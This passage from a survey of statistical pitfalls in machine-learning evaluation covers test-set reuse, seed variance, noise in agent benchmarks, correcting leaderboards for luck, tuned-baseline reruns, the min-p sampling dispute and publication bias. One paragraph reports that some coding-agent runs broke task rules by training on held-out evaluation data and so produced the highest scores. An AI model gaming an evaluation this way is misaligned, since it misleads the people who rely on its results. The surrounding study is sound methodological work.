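In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) made an early proposal that researchers report the best score they would expect after one tuning try, two tries and so on, instead of a single best score. Readers could then compare two methods at the same tuning budget and see whether the ranking depends on it.

### Using one test set many times

The best score from k runs rises only slowly as k grows. Scores can rise much faster when researchers use earlier test results to decide what to try next. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues compare this to the garden of forking paths, because each result determines the next analysis and different data would have led to different analyses.

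Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far this can go with a method that learns nothing about the task. Imagine a competition with 12,000 yes-or-no labels that the organizers keep secret. They use 4,000 of them to score entries on a public leaderboard and save 8,000 for the final ranking. A contestant then takes these steps:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50% on the leaderboard.
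3. Combine the kept lists by majority vote, label by label, and submit the result.

Each random list scores about 50% on the leaderboard, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points. Out of 1,000 submissions, the contestant keeps the roughly 500 that score above 50%, and these average about 50.6%. Voting adds up their small advantages, so the combined list scores about 61% on the leaderboard. It scores about 50% on the other 8,000 labels, because nothing the contestant saw depended on them.

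The best of the 1,000 random lists alone would have scored about 52.6%. The gain from picking the best grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the gain from voting grows with the square root of the number itself. A developer who tests hundreds of small changes on one benchmark, keeps those that raise the score and combines them unintentionally follows much the same procedure.

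Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Random guesses rarely set a new record, so the contestant learns very little from them, and the attack barely worked in Blum and Hardt's simulations. The Ladder's worst-case guarantee is weaker than that of a test set used once. Quadrupling the number of labels halves an ordinary standard error but reduces the Ladder's worst-case error by only about 37%. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improved this to about 43% with a randomized version.

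The Ladder only tracks the best score so far. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets researchers check any result against the same held-back set many times. It compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-back data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-back set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-back figure with some random noise added. After a fixed number of these corrections, it stops answering. The method borrows from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any one person's record can affect a published answer. Limiting what researchers can learn about individual examples makes it harder for them to fit a model to those examples' quirks.

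The team tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-back ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst chose up to 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and built a classifier from them. With ordinary reuse of the held-back set, the classifier scored over 63% on it, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overestimate. In a second test, where 20 attributes carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

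The experiment had far fewer held-back examples than the proof requires, so the proof's guarantee does not cover it. By the paper's formula, it would take about 11 million held-back examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that 1,000 answers are all within four points of the truth, even with a budget of one correction. The team says the proof's settings are not meant for direct use.

These constructions show that reusing a test set can cause overfitting, but not that it usually does. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that contestants who ignore a new score unless it clearly beats their previous best are, in effect, applying the Ladder's rule themselves.

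## Experiments that vary only chance: seeds, data splits and sample size

Researchers measure how noisy a real experiment is by repeating it and changing only chance factors, such as the random seed or the data split. Any difference between the repeats is noise, and a published improvement of the same size could be noise too.

### One algorithm against itself

The best-known early example comes from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues used an algorithm called TRPO to train a simulated animal to run. They trained it ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. The difference was statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.0016), although only the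 seeds varied. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reports similar splits for TRPO and a second algorithm.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and one of those splits always puts the five best runs together. A single split therefore shows that luck can produce such a gap, but not how often it does. The example still mattered because researchers were comparing algorithms using this few runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and that some papers averaged only their best runs.

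Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much results from a few runs vary. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which the program gets only two to three hours of play per game. They drew small groups at random from each algorithm's 100 runs, 100,000 times, and calculated the score that papers usually report, the median across the games. The spread of these medians shows the range of scores the same team might have published with other seeds.

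The published medians came from 5 to 20 runs, and some were far too high or too low. The algorithm OTR had a better published score than DER, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the average median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03, on a scale where 1 is human performance. That difference is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a rival.

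Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. They needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement. Researchers in the field had assumed that 20 or 30 runs were enough. More runs are often impractical, since five runs on each game of the full Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 GPU-days. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommended reporting error bars and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. This mean varies much less than the median from one group of runs to another.

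### Which kind of chance matters most

Researchers who repeat their training runs often change only the random numbers the model starts from. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues tested whether this captures most of the noise in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used five tasks: two with images, two with text, and one that predicts which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness, they trained the model 200 times, varying only that source.

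The choice of examples for training and testing produced the most variance (the square of the standard deviation). The model's random initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as the order in which the model saw the examples. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the tuning 20 times with each of three common search methods. Randomness in the search produced, on average, about as much variance as the initial weights. So someone who trains five models from different initial weights on one fixed split of the data misses the largest source of variance.

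The noise from the choice of data was close to what the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) predicts from the size of the test set alone. The practical advice is to vary all the sources of chance at once. Ideally, a team would draw a new split and repeat all the tuning for every run, but few have the computing power to do that. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a procedure using about 1/51 of the computation comes closer to this ideal when it randomizes more of the sources.

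They also found that the noise was about as large as the typical gain from one record score to the next on the same tasks. A gain smaller than the noise can still be real, but one comparison can't establish it. Several such gains can also add up to real progress.

### Language models and agents

Language models add prediction noise because their answers vary from one try to the next. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed. Two of the tests, taken from mathematics competitions, had 30 and 40 questions, so each question was worth 3.3 or 2.5 points. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points from seed to seed. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but the standard deviation for 30 questions answered independently can't exceed 9.1 points, so the largest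 figures are probably gaps between a model's best and worst runs.

Five of the nine models are versions of a sixth, a small DeepSeek model, trained further with reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues showed that the gains from recent methods on the 30-question test all fell within the range of the original model's scores. By itself this is weak evidence against the gains, because several of the published scores were averages of 16 to 64 runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, an average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of only 1.25.

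Their retest is better evidence. When they ran all the models with the same software and settings, scores were well below the published ones, and reinforcement learning on top of the DeepSeek models gave little or no statistically significant improvement. Supervised training on worked solutions gave more consistent gains. They recommend at least ten runs per model. Ten runs reduce the noise from the model's answers, but the test has only 30 questions, so a real gain of a few points could easily go undetected.

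Scores also vary by chance for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent setups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the setup, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always pick the most probable next word, but results still varied between runs because of rounding and the way servers group requests. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two such runs on the same bug. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in one file and put its new code in the wrong place, while in the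 second it searched a whole folder and fixed the bug.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. But rerunning the same tasks does not reduce data noise, the error that comes from the choice of tasks. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for a single run. Since variances add, the choice of tasks also contributes 1.5 points.

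Other agent benchmarks are noisier, especially small ones. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports scores for one unchanged agent that its developers tested repeatedly on five benchmarks. The standard deviations ranged from 4.5 to 20.8 points, though each comes from only four or five measurements. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on a single expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. By contrast, five runs in *AgentLens* (2026) had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The agent passed 16 of the 32 test cases in some runs and failed them in others, but these changes largely canceled out in the total score.

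Noise doesn't always change the ranking. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make software run faster, scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across three rounds. The same agents finished first, second and last every time, and only closely ranked agents in the middle changed places. Some benchmarks now require repeated trials. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 accepts only entries with at least five public trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

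The most detailed study of a single task shows that noise can also hide real differences. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored each result by its AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The pairings' average AUCs differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between identical runs, 0.0107. In comparisons of two agents on the same model, using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

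They then gave the agents a larger model from the same family, which scored 0.0091 higher on average. That gain was 7.1 standard errors from zero, so it was almost certainly real. But if they had run each model only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

Choosing the run with the top score favors runs with errors that raise scores, as well as lucky runs. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules of the task, for example by training on labeled data reserved for evaluation, and the seven highest scores all came from these runs. After Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka excluded the runs that broke the rules, keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program, but ranking the agents would take far more than a few attempts.

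### Small samples

When scientists use machine learning, the number of people or cases often limits precision more than the number of runs. Suppose a team trains a model to recognize a disease from 100 brain scans. Setting aside a test set would leave too few scans for training, so the team uses cross-validation. It divides the scans into ten groups, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until it has tested on every group.

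Varoquaux (2017) found in *Cross-validation failure* that cross-validated accuracy has error bars of about ±10 points with 100 cases. The formula for a simple test set of that size gives similar error bars of ±9.8 points at 50% accuracy and ±7.8 at 80%. A model that scores 59% on 100 cases, where guessing would give 50%, may therefore have learned nothing.

Many researchers calculate the error from the spread of the ten group scores, but Varoquaux found that this strongly underestimates it. The ten scores are not independent, because any two training sets share eight of their nine groups. If the 100 scans happen to be unusually easy to classify, all ten scores will be too high.

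In language processing, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that underpowered experiments are widespread and that papers rarely evaluate their results statistically. It gives the example of a comparison in which 65% of all people prefer the new system. A study with 25 raters would find a significant preference only about 30% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 85 raters. The paper also warns that low power leads to exaggerated estimates of effects.

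Detecting correlations between brains and behavior takes far larger samples. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, drew small samples from very large brain-imaging datasets to see which links between brain differences and traits such as cognitive ability would hold up. Thousands of people may be necessary because a study needs about 780 people to detect a true correlation of 0.1 with 80% power, and about 3,100 to detect one of 0.05. With 25 people, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be significant, so a study could detect a true correlation of 0.1 only by overestimating it about fourfold. Brain-wide studies also test tens of thousands of locations or more, so they need an even stricter significance threshold.

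This conclusion applies most clearly to studies that test each brain location separately. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that models combining signals from many regions can replicate with fewer people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, point to study design as another way to improve replicability.

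Drawing small samples from one large dataset can also bias estimates of replicability. *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* (Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet, 2025) examines this problem. Any dataset contains some correlations that arose by chance, and resampling can carry them into the smaller samples. Two samples from the same dataset can therefore show the same correlation even if it would be absent in new data.

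### Correcting a leaderboard for luck

The model at the top of a leaderboard is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how lucky, without running any model again. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified as it stood in February 2026, with 173 entries (mostly combinations of a model and an agent program) and 500 tasks. Two entries shared the lead with 79.2%. The method works as follows:

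1. Make a table with a row for each task and a column for each entry, showing which tasks each entry solved.
2. Draw 268 rows at random, allowing repeats. Each row keeps the results of all 173 entries, so a hard task remains hard for everyone.
3. Rank the entries on these 268 tasks. Take the winner's score there and subtract the same entry's score on all 500 tasks. The difference is the luck that helped it win this draw.
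4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268.
6. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

The ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 rows each time, but it treats the small gaps on the real leaderboard as true differences in ability, when many of them are noise. Drawing only 268 rows adds enough noise to outweigh those gaps, so closely ranked entries change order as they might on a new set of tasks. That number is 500 to the power of 0.9, a conventional choice with no exact justification.

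Xu and colleagues estimated that the leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified were inflated by 0.90 points, and correcting for this lowers them to 78.3%. The two leaders are tied, so the 0.90 is the average of the corrections for first and second place. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points, and it rises to 1.91 if each draw has only 12 tasks.

The order is uncertain, since the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the same draws and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues took the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of its results, and they put entries in the same tier if their ranges shared at least one rank. The leading tier contains 13 entries, whose ranges all include sixth place. With 95% ranges, it contains 24.

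During 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.90 points. The comparison is rough, because the estimate describes the leaders of February 2026, and the records they beat were inflated too. But a simple test also suggests that these seven increases were too small to rule out chance. An increase of less than 0.90 points is at most four tasks out of 500, and even if the new leader solved everything the old one did and four tasks more, the p-value would be 0.125. Some of the seven may still have been real improvements.

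To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, 200 times each. They picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other, so that luck in the first half would not affect the second score. On average, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. The correction worked less well for second place on that benchmark, turning an overstatement of 0.66 points into an understatement of 0.72.

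The split-half result also suggests that 0.90 is too low. Inflation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so 1.96 points on 250 tasks corresponds to about 1.4 on 500. In a simulation modeled on SWE-bench Verified, where Xu and colleagues knew every entry's true ability, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high.

Small benchmarks had the largest corrections. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has 50 tasks, the correction lowered the leader's score by 3.86 points, and 19 of 81 models shared the top tier. On WildBench, which has 988 tasks, the correction was 0.09 points. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier.

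The method assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from a larger pool. But SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and tasks from one project may be hard or easy for the same models. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project vary together, their estimate of the inflation hardly changed, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to 4.

The proof also assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealization. When one model is far ahead, the method can subtract too much from its score. In a simulation of two models with true scores of 50% and 60%, the winner's score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points.

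The correction also accounts only for chance in which tasks were chosen for the test. It uses each entry's recorded answers, so it doesn't separately measure how much the scores would change if the agents ran again. Leaked test questions, repeated submissions tuned to the benchmark and selective reporting could inflate the scores further.

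## Comparisons repeated with equal tuning

Researchers check for a weak baseline by rerunning the published comparison, since correcting a leaderboard for luck can't reveal one. They run the old and new methods in the same code, with the same training data and tuning budget, and see whether the gain remains. Careful researchers choose each method's settings on separate validation data, retrain each method with its best settings and several new seeds, and use the test set only at the end.

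The budget matters because, as calculated earlier, if two methods are equally good but one gets 50 tries and the other gets five, the first appears to lead by about one standard deviation. But deciding what counts as equal tuning takes judgment. A method with four settings needs more tries than a method with one, and the range of values searched can favor either method.

### Reruns from 2018 to 2021

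*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared variants of the generative adversarial network (GAN), then the leading type of image generator. A GAN trains one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones. Later variants mostly changed the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimize. The study tried 100 random configurations of each variant on four image datasets. No variant consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper, and a worse algorithm could beat a better one if it had a larger computing budget.

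A follow-up by much of the same team again recommended the 2014 loss, but found that a technique called spectral normalization did help. The rerun's conclusion about the loss functions was correct, but image generators still improved by other means. Both studies had used fairly small networks, and in late 2018 another team's BigGAN roughly tripled the best score on a standard measure of image quality, largely by training bigger networks on larger batches.

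Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used an automatic tuner on the LSTM, a 1997 design, and on two newer designs, one of which had been found by computer search. Language models were scored at the time by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. On a standard text of about a million words, the design found by computer search had a published perplexity of 62.4. The tuned LSTM reached about 58 and beat both newer designs. Merity, Keskar and Socher independently got 57.3 from an LSTM, which confirms the result. Transformers had overtaken all of these designs by 2019.

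In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) could reproduce, with reasonable effort, seven of 18 neural recommender systems from leading conferences. They then tuned simple alternatives, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, and these often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In their larger 2021 follow-up, simple methods often beat 11 of 12 systems. For one influential system, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) found that a properly tuned older formula clearly outperformed the neural network meant to replace it.

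*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) studied networks that learn to place images of the same thing close together. Papers had often claimed more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Some had run the new method on a stronger network than the old method used, and many had chosen when to stop training by looking at test accuracy. Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for every method, gave each 50 rounds of automatic tuning on validation data and trained the best version ten times. The gains over time were "marginal at best". Roth, Milbich and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion that year, though they also found a simple addition to training that reliably helped.

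In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Unlike the other comparisons, theirs mostly ran the modified versions with the standard transformer's settings. This favors the standard version, and some changes may have failed only because they needed their own tuning. A few changes did help, including gated activation functions, which Meta later used in LLaMA. This suggests that such reruns can identify real improvements as well as false ones.

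### Choosing the datasets

Even when all methods are tuned equally, researchers can still affect the ranking through other choices about the comparison. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies* (2022), Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed an existing benchmark of methods that predict cancer patients' survival from genetic and clinical data. They ranked the methods under every combination of four choices that any such study has to make: which datasets to include, how to measure performance, what to do when a method crashes, and how to average over datasets. The rankings varied widely, although the methods and the underlying data stayed the same.

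Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues isolated the effect of dataset choice in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*. They compared forecasting methods on many datasets, then checked how each method would have ranked if a paper had reported only a few of them. Choosing the right four datasets, the number most papers in the field use, could make 46% of the methods look best and put 77% in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%. Recent deep-learning methods were more sensitive to dataset choice than classical ones.

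These experiments measure how much a researcher could gain by choosing which datasets to use. Nobody knows how many researchers deliberately choose datasets that favor their method, and someone who picks four for innocent reasons may also end up with a favorable set. A method that wins on four datasets may be the best for data of that kind, in which case the mistake is claiming that it is best more generally.

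### Min-p sampling

A recent dispute over language models shows both problems, and both sides have published much of their data. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p sampling, a rule for picking a model's next word. Their paper had the 18th-highest review scores at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, which earned it an oral presentation.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A temperature above 1 flattens these probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often and the text becomes more varied and eventually incoherent. Samplers limit the damage by cutting off unlikely tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least

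p_base × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the top token and p_base is a number the user chooses. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows that ends with the "dispersion of" something. At temperature 3 the model gives "light" 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. With p_base at 0.1, the threshold is 3.44%, so only the first two survive and "light" rises to 80.9%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps many more tokens, and "light" rises only to 38.2%.

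Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p produced better and more diverse text than other samplers, citing human ratings, a language model's ratings, two benchmarks and wide use among programmers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined all four kinds of evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*.

Fifty-four people rated stories by a Llama model for quality and diversity, at three temperatures and two cut-off strengths. The version of the paper that reviewers saw compared min-p only with top-p. The posted data also contained ratings for basic sampling, which has no cut-off, and these made up a third of the total. Nguyen and colleagues added them to the paper after Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that they were missing.

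The claim that min-p "consistently" scored higher came from one t-test, which tests for a difference between averages, on pooled data from all settings. In half of those settings top-p was 0.1, which usually leaves the model only its most probable word, so its stories barely differ. These stories scored around 2 out of 10 for diversity, against 6 to 8 for min-p, and lowered top-p's average. Schaeffer and colleagues excluded these settings and ran 12 separate tests, one for each combination of measure, temperature and rival sampler. Five gave p < 0.05, but only one was still significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

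That is enough to reject the word "consistently", but it doesn't show that the samplers are equal. All 12 differences favored min-p, and five were significant, where chance alone would give 0.6 on average. The tests are far from independent, though, because they share raters and stories. A more basic weakness of both analyses is that each condition had only three stories, and every rater read the same three. More raters would average out differences in taste, but testing whether new stories would score the same would require more stories.

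**A language model as judge.** GPT-4 Turbo compared each sampler's creative writing with text from basic sampling at temperature 1, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. They also found that Nguyen and colleagues had reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01% rather than 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%). The newest version of Nguyen and colleagues' paper gives 50.43% for top-p. These differences are smaller than the 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points.

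The full results in the newest version list 17 min-p entries and nine top-p entries. The best min-p entry won 56.5% of its comparisons, and the best top-p entry won 51.3%. With a different seed, the same min-p configuration won 52.9%, a drop one would expect after picking the best of many noisy scores.

For the equal-budget test, Schaeffer and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems also used in the original paper. They ran 18 models at 31 temperatures, with three seeds per configuration and six cut-off values for each sampler that has a cut-off, which took about 6,000 GPU-hours. For every N from 1 to 100, they drew N configurations at random for each sampler and kept the best score, then averaged that score over 150 repeats. In a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18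 models and that top-p did better for the other three.

Nguyen and colleagues objected that the critics' prompts used a format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied that format from the Nguyen team's public notebook. With the standard format, the results were nearly identical, except that min-p scored higher on two Gemma models.

The results Nguyen and colleagues report mostly fit the critics' account. On GSM8K at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of the problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. But with the usual cut-offs and temperatures below 0.5, the best scores were 40.3% for min-p and 40.0% for top-p, a difference of four problems out of 1,319. Min-p had a large advantage only at settings where both methods scored much worse. On GPQA, the other benchmark, Mistral 7B at temperature 3 scored 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with top-p. The questions have four options, so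 guessing would score about 25%.

However, the critics' search also had a gap, because it stopped at a min-p cut-off of 0.3. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B scored highest on GSM8K, at 44.1%, with a cut-off of 0.7. That figure is probably too high, because it was the best of 25 configurations and there was no matching search for top-p. A cut-off that strict also removes most of the variety that min-p is supposed to allow. Still, the equal-budget test cannot rule out a gain at cut-offs above 0.3.

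The reviewed paper claimed that 54,000 GitHub repositories with a combined 1.1 million stars used min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the leading language-model projects had only about 453,000 stars combined. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the paper's figures, which came from a search for the method's name that returned many false matches. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair had praised the method's adoption. The replacement figure counts the stars of large software packages that include min-p as an option, which is weak evidence of how many people use it.

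### The reply to the critique

Nguyen and colleagues answered with a second human study. They replaced the three short samples with one full story, paid raters to read for longer, and raised top-p's weakest setting from 0.1 to 0.9. Ratings for one of the two cut-off strengths were as follows, with quality first and diversity second:

| Temperature | Basic sampling | Top-p (0.9) | Min-p (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
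| 1 | 7.43 / 6.70 | 6.67 / 6.23 | 7.57 / 6.97 |
| 2 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 7.37 / 6.97 | 7.50 / 7.10 |
| 3 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.23 / 1.27 | 5.80 / 5.90 |

Min-p is far ahead of top-p at temperature 3, but its text is worse and less varied there than at temperature 2. Top-p at its best temperature comes within 0.13 points of min-p on both quality and variety, which is less than the standard errors of 0.2 to 0.4. Someone who can choose the temperature therefore gains little or nothing measurable from min-p.

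One disputed number could change this. The paper reports that min-p, with the looser cut-off of 0.05 at temperature 2, scored 7.80 for diversity, the highest in the study, and 6.03 for quality. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated a diversity score of 5.80 from the posted data, but the newest version of the paper still has 7.80. If 7.80 is right, min-p increases diversity but somewhat lowers quality, as its inventors say, whereas if 5.80 is right, that setting is worse on both measures than min-p at temperature 1.

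Nguyen and colleagues also defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that users often pick a temperature and keep it. Such a comparison is reasonable for someone who wants a sampler that tolerates a badly chosen temperature. It does not support the claim of "superior performance across benchmarks and temperatures", because a user who wants correct mathematics would lower the temperature.

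The best remaining evidence for min-p comes from a test of the trade-off between accuracy and diversity on GSM8K. The test ran 20 configurations each of min-p and top-p and measured how varied the correct answers were. Min-p gave better combinations of accuracy and variety. Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep does not contradict this result, because the tuning was equal and their sweep measured only accuracy. But the result covers one model on one set of problems. In another test, GPT-4o directly compared stories by two small models. At temperature 1, min-p got the higher creativity score in five of six pairings, but the test used only three story prompts.

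Nguyen and colleagues say that others, including the developers of another sampler, have replicated their gains at medium and high temperatures. *Min-k Sampling*, which proposes another competing sampler, reports that probability-based samplers such as min-p collapse at extreme temperatures. Both could be right, because min-p's results at high temperatures can depend on its cut-off. At temperature 3, Mistral 7B solved none of the GSM8K problems with min-p at its usual cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.1, but it solved between 13% and 40% of them with much stricter cut-offs, from 0.3 to 0.7.

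On balance, the critics refuted the broad claim. Min-p does make high temperatures less damaging. It is still unclear whether it produces better creative writing than a well-chosen top-p setting, and finding out would take many more stories per condition.

Others built on the claim before anyone checked it. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, points to an award-winning NeurIPS 2025 paper that used min-p to try to increase diversity, found that models' answers stayed very similar, and concluded that the fix had to come from training. He argues that the experiment provides no evidence about samplers that really increase diversity. His flat statement that min-p doesn't increase it is too strong, since his own 2025 paper called for more research on whether samplers perform alike. He also calls the adoption figures "fabricated", but his evidence only supports a careless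 search.

Schaeffer found the same tuning problem in the ICLR 2026 oral paper on p-less sampling, whose main results compare the method with others at their default settings. When its authors tuned the other methods more broadly on one model, top-p came within 0.003 of p-less sampling on their combined measure (0.264 to 0.267). Most of the advantage also disappeared in Schaeffer's own runs with equal tuning budgets, which he describes as preliminary.

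### Limits of the evidence from reruns

A method that fails to beat a tuned baseline may still be better. Suppose a new method is better on average than four equally good rivals by one standard deviation of the run-to-run noise. If each method runs once on one dataset, at least one rival will score higher about half the time. Like the original study, a rerun needs enough seeds and datasets to detect the gain being tested.

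The new method may also have benefits that the rerun did not measure. If it needs two tuning tries to reach a score that takes the baseline fifty, it saves a lot of computing, but a comparison of best scores at a large tuning budget won't show this. Schaeffer acknowledges this possible benefit for p-less sampling, which has no settings to tune and works well at high temperatures. Scale can matter too, since a design that only matches the old one on a million words of text may beat it on a billion.

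The people who rerun a comparison can also make mistakes. They may know the old method better than the new one, search the wrong range of values, or follow faulty instructions, as happened with the GSM8K prompts. Original authors have an incentive to tune their own method harder, while critics who set out to debunk it have an incentive to tune it less.

These cases are also hard to generalize from, because researchers tend to rerun results they already doubt. The min-p critique began when a Stanford student spent three months trying to improve on the method and concluded that he could make any sampler look best by choosing which results to show. Reruns that confirm a published gain are also harder to publish. So the failure rate among rerun papers is probably higher than in machine learning as a whole.

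Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting papers from a fixed set of conferences instead of choosing papers they already doubted. But they could test only the seven systems they managed to reproduce, and the other 11 may have been better or worse. Even if the seven were a random sample, six failures out of seven would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 42% to nearly 100%.

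## Counting the missing results: publication bias and selective reporting

Reruns can only test published papers. They can't show how many other comparisons failed and went unreported, and a published success is weaker evidence if many did. Publication bias is hard to measure because researchers can't see the unpublished studies.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the share with positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Journals may have rejected null results, or authors may have left them unpublished or reworked the analysis until something was significant. It is also possible, though much less likely, that scientists' hypotheses are nearly always right. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a list of studies compiled regardless of their results.

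### Studies with a complete list

The US drug regulator, the FDA, has such a list because companies seeking drug approval must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's reviews. The published effect was also 32% larger than in the reviews.

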